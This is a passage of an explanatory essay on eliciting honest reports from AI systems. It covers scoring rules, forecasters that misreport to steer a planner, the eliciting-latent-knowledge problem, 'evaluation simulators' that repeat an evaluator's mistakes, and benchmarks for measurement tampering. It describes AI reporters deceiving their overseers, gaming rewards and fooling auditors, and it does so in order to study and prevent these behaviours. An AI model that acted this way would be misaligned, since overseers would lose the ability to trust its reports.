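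The reward also must not depend on the reporter's own account. In the grid world, the reward was based on the simulator's record of which object the Actor had picked up. If the researchers had instead given the reward whenever the Reporter wrote that the Actor had the right object, the Reporter would have learned to write this every time. The same problem arises when a user rates a coding agent's work after reading only its summary, because the user can't tell whether the summary is accurate.

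### Reporters with different interests

In all these cases, the reporter gained when the planner did. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied communication between two sides whose interests only partly overlap. Economists call the communication in their model cheap talk, because messages take no effort or money to send and the sender is free to lie.

In the standard example, the truth is a number *ω* that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The reporter sees *ω* and sends a message, and the planner then chooses a number *a*. The planner loses (*a* − *ω*)², so it wants *a* to equal *ω*. The reporter loses (*a* − *ω* − *b*)², so it wants *a* to exceed *ω* by a fixed bias *b*. For instance, *ω* could be the share of a budget that a project deserves, and the reporter could always prefer to give the project a little more than that share.

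If the planner believed every number it heard, the reporter would add *b* to the truth. A planner that expected this would subtract *b*, and the reporter would then have reason to add more. The planner therefore can't rely on exact reports, but it can rely on reports that only name a range. When the planner hears a range, its best choice is the midpoint. For the reporter to name the right range every time, it must be indifferent between the midpoints of the ranges on either side of a boundary *t* when the truth is exactly *t*. The reporter's preferred choice, *t* + *b*, must then be halfway between those midpoints, so each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it.

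If there are *N* ranges and the first has length *ℓ*₁, their lengths add up to *Nℓ*₁ + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. So *N* ranges are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. With a bias of 1/20, this quantity is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the reporter can send at most three distinguishable messages. The three ranges are 0 to 0.133, 0.133 to 0.467, and 0.467 to 1. The lowest range is the narrowest because a reporter that wants a high number is more believable when it reports a low one.

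With a bias of 1/4 or more, even two ranges are impossible, and the planner learns nothing from any message. The same happens in the ship-or-hold example if the reporter always wants the planner to ship, because it would call all code clean. Communication can also fail when the bias is small. If the planner ignores every message, the reporter has no reason to make its messages informative, and then the planner is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this outcome babbling.

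With a bias of *b* = 1/20, three messages still reduce the planner's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. The reporter's average loss is the planner's average squared error plus *b*², so the reporter is also worse off than if the planner knew the exact truth. Both would gain if the reporter could commit in advance to exact honesty. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists other possible sources of credibility, such as a reliable record and repeated dealings.

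Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the reporter's position. They gave each model the truth, the bias and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. The models typically reported the truth plus their bias, such as 0.52 for a truth of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, rather than a vague range. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full disclosure), their messages averaged about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, while the most informative strategy in Crawford and Sobel's theory scores 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

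A planner that knows the bias can subtract it from the reported number to get the true value. Even a planner that takes the number at face value does better than it would with strategic ranges. At a bias of 0.12, its squared error would be at most 0.014, compared with an average of 0.035 under the best two-range strategy. The risk is larger if the planner doesn't know the bias, or if the bias changes from case to case. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites studies in which receivers trusted messages too much even though they knew the sender's incentives.

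The models may be able to play strategically even though they were open. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges the theory predicts, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often stated a correct range. The strongest did so in 84% to 99% of its messages. Reporting ranges usually increased the models' own losses, because the simulated planner learned from past messages how to interpret each report, and a model gains nothing by being vague with such a planner. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

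These models also read about their incentives only in a prompt. A reporter that learns from a biased reward over many rounds might behave differently. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which senders trained by reward tended to become less informative as their bias grew.

The study also shows that results depend heavily on how a planner reads its reports. The original analysis took the first number in each message, so it read "Interval 7" as 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. In one condition, GPT-5.5 stated the theory's exact ranges in 80% of its messages, but the original analysis gave its messages an informativeness score of only 0.17. When the researchers handled each message format separately, the score rose to 0.54.

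### Scoring forecasts

If a report is a forecast, a developer can reward it for accuracy by comparing it with what happens. Suppose the reporter says that a plan will succeed with probability *f*, and let *y* be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, charges the reporter (*f* − *y*)². If the reporter believes the true probability is *p*, it expects to lose

*(p − f)² + p(1 − p)*

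The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the reporter does best by setting *f* equal to *p*. For example, a reporter that believes a plan has a 0.7 chance of success expects to lose 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.25 if it reports 0.9. Other penalties that look reasonable lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *f* and *y*, the same reporter would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1.

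A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of paying an expert five dollars whatever happens. This payment rule is proper, but it gives the expert no reason to be honest.

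A strictly proper rule rewards honesty, but an honest forecast may be of little use if the reporter has little information. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), proper rules also differ in how strongly they reward a reporter for gathering costly evidence. Under the Brier score, a reporter that gives a plan even odds expects to lose 0.25. If a test would move its estimate to either 0.9 or 0.1, running it would reduce the expected loss to 0.09, so the reporter gains from the test if it costs less than 0.16. If the test costs more, the developer can make it worthwhile by multiplying all the scores by a large enough constant.

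Rewarding accurate forecasts is closely related to rewarding the planner's success. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) restates the known result that a scoring rule is proper exactly when it matches the loss some decision-maker would suffer by acting on the forecast. So if the reporter in the ship-or-hold example receives the planner's payoff, and the planner has its own payoffs right, the reporter can't do better than to be honest. But the planner ships whether the chance of a defect is 2% or 9%, so the reporter earns the same reward for saying either. Making the number itself accurate takes a strictly proper score, because rewarding success only teaches the reporter to say whatever leads to the right action.

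### When the forecast decides which plan the planner tries

The case for the Brier score assumes that the forecast doesn't influence what happens. A planner that chooses among plans breaks this assumption, because it tries only one and nobody finds out how the others would have gone.

Suppose plan A would succeed with probability 0.6 and plan B with probability 0.1. The planner picks the plan with the higher forecast, and the reporter is scored by the Brier loss on that plan alone. If the reporter is honest, the planner picks A and the reporter's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the reporter instead says that A has a 0.05 chance and B a 0.1 chance, the planner picks B. The reporter's forecast for B is correct, so its expected loss is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, but the planner's chance of success falls from 60% to 10%.

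The reporter in this example has no preference among the plans themselves, but it can reduce its loss by steering the planner toward a predictable one. The unavoidable part of its loss, *p*(1 − *p*), is smaller for predictable plans, and a plan that will almost certainly fail is very predictable. Checking the reporter's record wouldn't reveal the problem, because all its false forecasts are about plans that nobody tried.

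Other scoring rules have the same problem as the Brier score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) proved in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that if forecasts can influence the choice of plan in any way, no ordinary scoring rule with real incentives guarantees honesty. If every honest forecast leads the planner to a plan that is hard to predict, the reporter may gain by misstating its forecasts for both plans, including the one the planner tries.

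Training can produce this kind of steering in a small neural network. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, built a toy environment with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, and trained networks to forecast the outcome of each action for a simulated decision-maker. During training, the forecasts for the chosen actions kept improving, but average accuracy across all actions dropped sharply and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Hudson had deliberately let the training adjust each forecast for its effect on the decision, which training on historical data would not do. Hudson argues that a model might learn to steer even without such training if, for example, it searches for the forecast with the best expected score.

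### Trying plans at random

The known repair is for the planner to choose partly at random, giving every plan some chance, and to divide the score by the probability with which it chose the plan. If it tries a plan with probability 0.05, it multiplies the reporter's score by 20. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give a short proof that this works. Let *d*ₐ be the probability of trying plan *a*, and *S*ₐ the reporter's expected score on that plan. The reporter's total expected score is then

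*Σₐ dₐ · (Sₐ / dₐ) = Σₐ Sₐ*

The probabilities cancel, so the reporter can't gain by changing them. Its expected score is the same as if the planner had tried every plan and scored every forecast.

In the example with plans A and B, suppose the planner picks the plan with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time.

| How the planner chooses and scores | Expected loss if honest | Expected loss if steering to B |
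|---|---|---|
| Always picks the higher forecast | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Picks it 95% of the time, unweighted score | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Picks it 95% of the time, weighted score | 0.33 | 0.63 |

If the planner randomises without the weights, the reporter still gains by steering, because the planner rarely tries A and so the reporter is seldom penalised for its false forecast. With the weights, steering nearly doubles the expected loss.

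Chen and colleagues compare the planner to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to grade, they will neglect the others. To keep their effort even, the assistant has to give every question some chance of being graded and give more weight to the less likely ones when they are graded.

This lottery must give every plan some chance of being tried. If two reporters disagree only about a plan that the planner never tries, any given report has the same expected score for both of them, so no scoring rule can make each of them strictly prefer its own honest forecast. In the example, trying plan B 5% of the time lowers the planner's success rate only from 60% to 57.5%. The loss is much greater if a bad plan could do serious damage. If the planner in the earlier search gave each of the 990 unsafe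 plans a 1 in 100,000 chance, it would still carry out an unsafe plan in about 1% of its searches.

Trying bad plans less often creates another problem, because their scores then need larger weights. Suppose the reporter honestly gives plan B a 0.1 chance of success, and the planner tries B and it succeeds. The reporter's loss is 0.81 before weighting. After weighting, it is 16.2 if the planner had a 5% chance of trying B, and 810 if the chance was 1 in 1,000. Chen and colleagues proved that the worst-case payment grows without limit as the probability of trying a plan approaches zero. A model in training therefore gets most of its useful feedback from a few rare, very large scores, so it needs a lot of data. Hudson adds that a human decision-maker may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices, and may be unable to commit to trying a sufficiently bad plan.

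### Alternatives to randomising

If the planner only needs to know which plan is best, it can give the reporter a share of its success. Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy that offers an expert a percentage of its profit for a recommendation. The company can follow the recommendation every time, because the expert earns most when the company does. Dasgupta and colleagues rewarded their Reporter in essentially this way.

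Giving the reporter a share of the success doesn't by itself make its forecasts accurate, since it can recommend the right plan and still exaggerate the plan's chances. Boeken and colleagues add a bonus for accuracy on the chosen plan, small enough that the reporter never gains by recommending a worse one. Suppose the reporter's reward is 1 if the plan succeeds, plus 0.4 times one minus its Brier loss. Its expected reward is 0.90 if it is honest and the planner picks A, but only 0.46 if it steers the planner to B. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between any two plans, so it almost disappears when a search finds many plans of nearly equal value. The forecasts for rejected plans can also still be wrong, which matters if the best plan becomes unavailable.

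This method also requires someone to measure success correctly. Hudson points out that it can fail when the outcome changes the decision-maker's preferences or ability to report honestly. The method is harder to apply when the reporter has its own stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules that compensate such experts when an honest forecast leads to a decision they like less.

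Boeken and colleagues' other remedy removes the advantage of predictable plans. If the planner can try the same plan several times, it can estimate the unavoidable loss *p*(1 − *p*) from the results and subtract it. An honest reporter then expects a loss of zero whether the planner picks A or B, so it gains nothing by steering the choice. But the method doesn't penalize the reporter for misstating the chances of a plan that the planner never tries. It also needs at least two results for each plan the planner tries, so it wouldn't work for a plan that the planner can carry out only once.

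Hudson's solution is to make two or more reporters compete. Each reporter's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, and the planner acts on the most favourable forecast for each plan. Suppose one reporter says A has a 0.05 chance while the other honestly says 0.6. The planner picks A, and the first reporter expects to score −0.30 while its rival expects to score 0.30. If both tell the same lie, each scores zero, but either could gain by switching to the truth. A reporter doesn't gain by steering the planner towards a predictable plan, because that makes forecasting easier for both.

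The proof assumes that all the reporters know the true probabilities. In Hudson's toy environment, networks trained to compete didn't learn to steer, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Competition also largely removed steering from networks that had already learned it. Boeken and colleagues tested their estimates on synthetic data. Neither study involved a language model.

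## Training a reporter on questions with known answers

A developer can reward a plan's success, or score a forecast, only if someone can find out what happened. If a thief swaps the SmartVault's diamond for a good enough fake, nobody will find out. The obvious workaround is to train the reporter on cases where people know the answer, and rely on it to keep answering correctly in cases where they don't. Machine-learning researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation.

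Christiano and colleagues first consider training the reporter, which they attach to the SmartVault's predictor, on questions that people can answer. These questions are about a vault run by a weak AI. Its plans are simple enough that people can tell what happened from the footage and the list of actions, and when it tampers with a sensor, it does so obviously. People answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The developer then uses the reporter to judge a stronger AI's plans, which people can't follow.

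The method could well work, because the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to translate the predictor's existing conclusions into human terms.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

To find out how the method could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagined a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. It also includes the probabilities of each variable's values given the variables it depends on. A variable can be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as detailed as the voltage on a wire. The predictor enters the footage so far and the proposed actions, computes the probabilities of everything else, and uses them to predict what the camera will show next. The people who label the cases see the actions and all the footage, and infer what happened using their own Bayes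 net, which has different variables.

The direct translator calculates the value of each human variable from the predictor's variables. For example, people might think of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the point with the diamond and checks which human category that point falls into. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage in the predictor's net, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

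Suppose that in a training case a robber takes the diamond in full view of the camera. The predictor's variables put the diamond in the robber's pack, so the direct translator answers that it is gone. A person watching the footage would agree, so the human simulator gives the same answer. Now suppose the robber first makes the camera replay an old recording. The direct translator still answers that the diamond is gone, because the predictor's variables still put it in the pack. But the footage shows the diamond on its pedestal, so the human simulator answers that it is safe. Both reporters have perfect training scores, so nobody can tell from the scores which one training produced.

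Real neural networks don't reason this neatly, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor could plausibly work this way at least some of the time. If anything, they expect messier predictors to make honesty harder to train. They reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case where it fails, because a method that works on human-level AI might fail with little warning on more capable systems.

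The two reporters tie only if no trick fools the people labelling the cases. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 10 wrong because a trick fooled them. The human simulator reproduces these mistakes, so it matches all 10,000 labels. The direct translator gives the true answer in those 10 cases and is penalised for it, so training favours the human simulator. Random labelling errors don't have this effect, because the human simulator can't predict them either.

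Christiano and colleagues think developers can deal with a small number of bad labels. Developers could penalise only the answers that a person is confident are wrong, or train an AI to point out how a label might be mistaken, so that people leave doubtful cases unlabelled. They could also find the few examples that most influence the reporter, then relabel them more carefully or drop them. The tolerable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be harmless, but a reporter that needs a billion examples might require a rate near 1 in a billion. Even perfect labels would only let an honest reporter score as well as one that predicts what a person would say.

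### Labelling cases that would fool an observer

To break the tie in favour of the direct translator, the developer needs training cases that would fool an observer but whose true answers someone knows. Christiano and colleagues considered three ways to get them and found a counterexample to each.

One way to get known answers is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator finds numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer who thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 checks for those and sees nothing amiss. A reporter that imitates this observer answers that nobody tampered with the camera, which is wrong according to the operator's label.

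However, the observer would have understood the trick if the operator had explained it. A reporter can therefore match the operator's labels by reasoning as a very thorough person would, checking for all hundred weaknesses. It would still miss an attack that relies on something nobody knows, such as a quirk of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

The developer could respond by teaching people more. AI assistants would help them run experiments and learn new facts, and the operator would use this knowledge to devise tricks that nobody could have understood before. Christiano had worked on ways to train trustworthy assistants, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. The report assumes for the sake of argument that these methods succeed.

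The remaining problem is that people might need far more computation than the predictor did to gain its knowledge in a form they understand. The predictor acquired that knowledge through training that adjusted its parameters until its forecasts improved. Training a system that explains why a protein folds as it does, for example, could take much more computation than training one that only predicts the shape. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little to the cost of the original AI, since otherwise developers could be tempted to do without it. Within that limit, people may never learn everything the predictor knows. A reporter that reasons like the best-informed people available would match all their labels and still miss tricks that depend on what they haven't learned.

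Imitative generalization is meant to close this gap by searching directly for the change to people's understanding of the world that would best let them predict the footage. People then adopt the change and use it to run the vault and label the results. If the search is as efficient as ordinary training, their model of the world should be about as good as the predictor's.

But the model that predicts best may not contain the things people ask about. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, an ontology being the set of things a model treats as making up the world. Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of a million, and they explain these counts in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally and one that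 stays still. Someone who switched from this model to the predictor's would forecast the counts better, but the predictor's model contains only cells, so they couldn't say where the diagonally moving object was unless they also knew which pattern of cells it corresponded to.

Physics provides the neatest examples of a mismatch, but Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy ones. A large language model might do some of its reasoning in ways that match no human concept and have no short explanation. It would then be unclear whether the model was stating its own conclusions or just predicting what a person would say.

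Christiano and colleagues don't think a mismatch between the model's concepts and human ones makes the problem hopeless. If people were given the program for a simulation of their own universe, they might be able to find the part that corresponds to a diamond, and it might be obvious when they had. But nobody has described a way to recognise the right correspondence that works for any model. And if the developer searches for one by training on labelled questions, the result may be the human simulator again. They therefore turned from better data to penalties on how the reporter computes its answers.

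### A proof that correct labels are not enough

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal proof of one reason it is hard. A training method that relies only on feedback about an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

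They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its reward. Arrows show what affects what, and the arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. In one example, an agent judges whether code is correct. Let *Y* be whether the code is correct, *D* the agent's answer and *E* a human engineer's verdict. The agent gets a reward of 1 if *D* matches *E*, and 0 otherwise. When the engineer can't observe *Y* directly, the diagram has no arrow from *Y* to *E*, and the verdict is only the engineer's best guess.

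Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for how the world works and another for how the agent takes it to work. An answer is truthful if *D* = *Y* in the world. An answer *d* is honest if, given what the agent observes (*o*), no other answer is more probable in the agent's own diagram:

*Pr(Y = d | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y | o) for every possible answer y*

An agent counts as honest only if it answers honestly in every situation that could arise, including situations that never came up in training.

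An honest answer can be false because the person giving it lacks information or has a mistaken model of the world. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will sometimes make a wrong offside call for lack of better information. Another referee has perfect linesmen but overrules a correct report because he wrongly believes that someone has bribed them.

If an agent has neither problem, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an agent's observations determine the answer, its best guesses are always right above some level of capability. The observations must leave no doubt at all to someone with a correct model of the world, so the result doesn't apply if even the best possible predictor could only call a theft 70% likely.

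An honest answer here is only a best guess. An agent that gives some code a 20% chance of a serious defect is honest if it answers "correct". The planner in the ship-or-hold example needs that chance to be below 10%, so it would have to ask for the probability instead.

Rewarding true answers does encourage honest ones, since an agent that wants to be right should always give its best guess. But developers can only reward what their evaluator believes to be true. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, which answers as the evaluator would. (They prefer this name to "human simulator" because the evaluator needn't be a person.)

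Suppose the engineer approves a certain kind of flawed code 80% of the time, and the agent can recognise both the kind and the flaw. The agent earns 0.8 on average by answering "correct" and 0.2 by answering "incorrect", so it does better by repeating the engineer's mistake. If the engineer approved such code only 30% of the time, the honest answer would earn 0.7 on average, and the agent would have no reason to copy the mistake. With two possible answers, then, an evaluator's mistakes give the agent a reason to answer falsely only where it can tell that the evaluator is more likely to be wrong than right.

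The main theorem applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, the engineer might label only code simple enough to judge perfectly, and the agent might later have to judge code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to see.

| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent that knows the truth | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, in training | Correct | Correct | Correct |
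| Obvious flaw, in training | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Hidden flaw, after training | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of giving the answer the engineer would give. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, so an agent that always tries to give the engineer's answer gets a perfect training score. If the training method could return any agent with a perfect score, it could return this one.

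If half of all real defects are too subtle for the engineer, the evaluation simulator has a false-clean rate of 0.5. That is above the ship-or-hold planner's limit of 0.444, although the agent missed no defects in training.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because Friedl and colleagues prove that training could produce an evaluation simulator but don't estimate how likely that is.

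The theorem applies only if the training method is indifferent between equally capable agents. By their definition, a method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Real training methods do favour some solutions over others that score equally well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks fit simpler functions earlier in training. If honest reporting is the simpler function, training may well produce it. But the definition depends on what the developers know, so a method that happens to favour honest agents gives them no guarantee unless they can show in advance that it does. For a predictor with a very different ontology, translation might be the more complicated function.

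Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch. Dropping this assumption would make the developers' task harder. It would also make honesty harder to define, because it isn't clear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something the agent's model doesn't contain.

The restriction to behaviour is more important. In the formal framework, an agent is just a rule that assigns answers to situations, so the developer has no information about how it arrives at those answers. A method that used the model's internal activations might distinguish an honest agent from an evaluation simulator before their answers differed. It would still need a way to identify which activations represent what the model believes.

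The evaluator must also make a mistake somewhere outside the training cases. That is nearly certain if every conceivable situation counts, but a developer may be able to limit the reporter to questions that the evaluator could have answered. This limit would defeat the purpose of the SmartVault's reporter, but a reporter limited this way could still be useful for a coding agent if the engineer is reliable but too slow or expensive to check every change.

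The theorems about when truth and honesty coincide, and about learnable mistakes, also require that the agent's answer affect nothing its reward depends on, apart from the reward itself. A reporter breaks this condition if its answers decide which plan the planner tries and its reward depends on how that plan turns out. The main theorem doesn't need this condition.

Friedl and colleagues offer no solution. They ask for experiments on whether honest behaviour generalises from easy questions to hard ones, though researchers had already run some such experiments.

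### Experiments with easy and hard cases

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text-based versions of the SmartVault problem. Each has a trusted set of cases, where several measurements all match the truth, and an untrusted set, where all the measurements can look good even when the outcome is bad.

In one version, short Python programs change the contents of a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check the contents' shine, their hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes "Diamond". In one program, a robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other lines have already rigged the shine measurement and the description. The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, including the rigged ones. They then tried to turn it into a detector of real diamonds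 without telling it which untrusted cases were fakes. They measured how often a detector scored a random real case above a random fake one, so guessing would score 0.5.

Training on the trusted cases alone is the baseline method for the SmartVault. It did worst on a set of stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target. The trusted stories were simple, while in some of the untrusted ones the AI fooled an auditor instead of making the money. A classifier trained on the trusted stories tended to rate these fakes above the real successes. It scored well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so it had learned something from the simple stories that was misleading on the harder ones.

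On most of the datasets, Roger and colleagues did better with methods that also used the untrusted cases, for instance by treating disagreement between measurements as a sign of tampering, though no method was perfect. In the dataset closest to the code example, the trusted cases were functions of up to four lines and the untrusted cases were longer functions. On this dataset, simple baselines beat the more elaborate methods, and all of them fell far short of a model trained on the true labels. The models had only 350 million to 7 billion parameters and were poor at predicting whether code would pass its tests, so some of these failures probably reflect a lack of knowledge.

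Larger models don't solve the problem reliably. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it on harder tasks. They compared this easy-to-hard method with methods that use no labels.

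In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem from two options. The researchers added a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, whereas changing the tense of a solution changed it by less than 2 points for most methods. In another test, the researchers asked the model whether statements from a fact-checking website were true. Almost every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

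These methods seem to pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the model, which may not be the truth. The example with the remark about the character most resembles the human simulator, because the methods picked up somebody's opinion instead of the truth. Such failures would also be hard to notice in real use, because Canavan and colleagues detected them using the right answers, which a developer who needs such a method doesn't have.

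The easy-to-hard method was good at picking out malicious computer commands with the larger model. It ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time, compared with only 67% with the smaller model. It was trained on number comparisons, so it needed no examples of malicious code. None of the methods reliably indicated when a question had no answer, and their scores for political opinions were about as confident as their scores for maths. A planner therefore couldn't use the reporter's confidence to decide which answers to check. Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, which might do better.

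### Training on labels with predictable mistakes

Other researchers study what happens when the labels are wrong. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one, much as a very capable AI would have to learn from people. The strong model is often more accurate than its teacher. This is consistent with the theorem on learnable mistakes, because that theorem is about agents that earn the highest possible reward. A student that doesn't fit its teacher's labels perfectly can avoid learning some of the teacher's mistakes.

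According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student model inherits the teacher's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites theoretical work in which students inherit their teachers' systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct those mistakes, and a gap remains between such students and models trained on true answers. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers biases present in both the teacher and the data, such as a misleading link between the right answer and a demographic group. It proposes retraining the student on the cases where it is most confident, which can help only if the student is less confident in its inherited mistakes than in its correct answers.

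Harris and colleagues leave the faulty feedback in place, but each training prompt describes the evaluator and its faults. After training, the developer describes a better evaluator than any used in training, hoping the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

In one test of honesty, the researchers showed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and asked whether the answer was correct. If the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing. If the user was right, it received at least 1 for agreeing and nothing for disagreeing. The value of *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how easily the evaluator could be swayed, which the model was told through a label. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, a value the model had never seen. They compared this model with one that got no labels and another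 that got shuffled labels.

| Model | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

A false positive is a wrong answer that the model calls correct. The two figures for the untrained model add up to 100%, so the false-positive rate is probably a share of all problems. The share of wrong answers that the models accepted, which corresponds to the false-clean rate, would then be higher than the rate in the table.

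The correctly labelled models also varied in a way the averages don't show. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to follow the label, while in the other three it stayed about as agreeable as before. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions, so a developer would have to test each trained model separately.

The reward also made the task easier than the SmartVault's. Whenever *s* was below 1, the model already earned more reward in training by rejecting a wrong answer than by agreeing with it, so it only had to continue the pattern from stricter evaluators. For the model without labels, rejecting and agreeing earned about the same reward on average if *s* was spread evenly, which may be why that model barely changed.

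In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political articles written from four points of view, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They labelled each article with its point of view and then asked the trained model for "UNBIASED" writing. An automated grader rated 64.8% of its responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the articles had no labels and 49.4% when the labels were shuffled. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels undid only part of the harm from the biased articles, and leaving the articles out would have worked better. The grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, so the researchers treat the result as showing only the direction of the effect.

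Developers using this approach accept that the model may become an evaluation simulator, and try to choose which evaluator it simulates. A model that simulated an infallible evaluator would be truthful. However, the training data contain no verdicts from such an evaluator, so the model might instead learn to give the answers that people would expect from one. Those answers would match the infallible evaluator's in every case that people can check.

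Correct labels can also undermine the training if the model doesn't believe them. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training in which a model answers a factual question and then says whether its answer was true. The researchers picked difficult questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests that it believed that answer. When they trained it to say that the right answer was true and its usual answer false, most of the honesty that would otherwise have carried over to new situations disappeared. Much of it came back when they reversed the labels to match the model's belief instead of the facts.

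This fits the theorem about when truth and honesty coincide. If a model believes something false, rewarding it for the correct answer means rewarding it for contradicting its belief. So a developer who wants an honest reporter should check that the model knows the answers to the training questions, for example by asking it each question several times before training and dropping those it consistently gets wrong.

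## Penalties meant to single out the honest reporter

Because a direct translator and a human simulator can give identical answers in training, Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how the two reporters compute those answers, and added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

*total loss = L + λR*

Here *L* is the average loss from wrong answers, *R* measures some feature of the reporter's computation, such as its size, and *λ* sets the penalty's strength. If both reporters answer everything correctly, *L* is zero for both, and ideal training picks the one with the lower *R*. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only feedback on behaviour. However, it is hard to find an *R* that is always lower for the direct translator.

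Christiano and colleagues searched for one with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a predictor for which the method might fail. The builder says which reporter the method should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder can then argue that the breaker's case is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter. To win, the breaker needs a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer to a question when the system knows the right one. The breaker doesn't have to show that the case is likely.

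### Complexity and computation time

A human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, because it reasons with all of it. A direct translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. This difference suggests penalising the reporter's complexity, for example by penalising the sum of the squares of its parameters. A developer could also train a separate reporter just for questions about where diamonds are. The translator would then need only a few definitions, while the simulator would still need most of the human model.

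A complexity penalty fails if the predictor is large enough. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, but the translator's grows as the predictor describes the world in finer detail. To count the people in a room, the translator might have to work up from fields to atoms, then to molecules, and then to bodies.

In the Game of Life example, the translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores rules for how objects behave, and its complexity grows more slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical object has *n* cells, the translator's complexity is *n*, and the simulator's is 600 + 10√*n*. The two are equal when *n* = 900.

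| Cells per object | Direct translator (invented cost) | Human simulator (invented cost) | Penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
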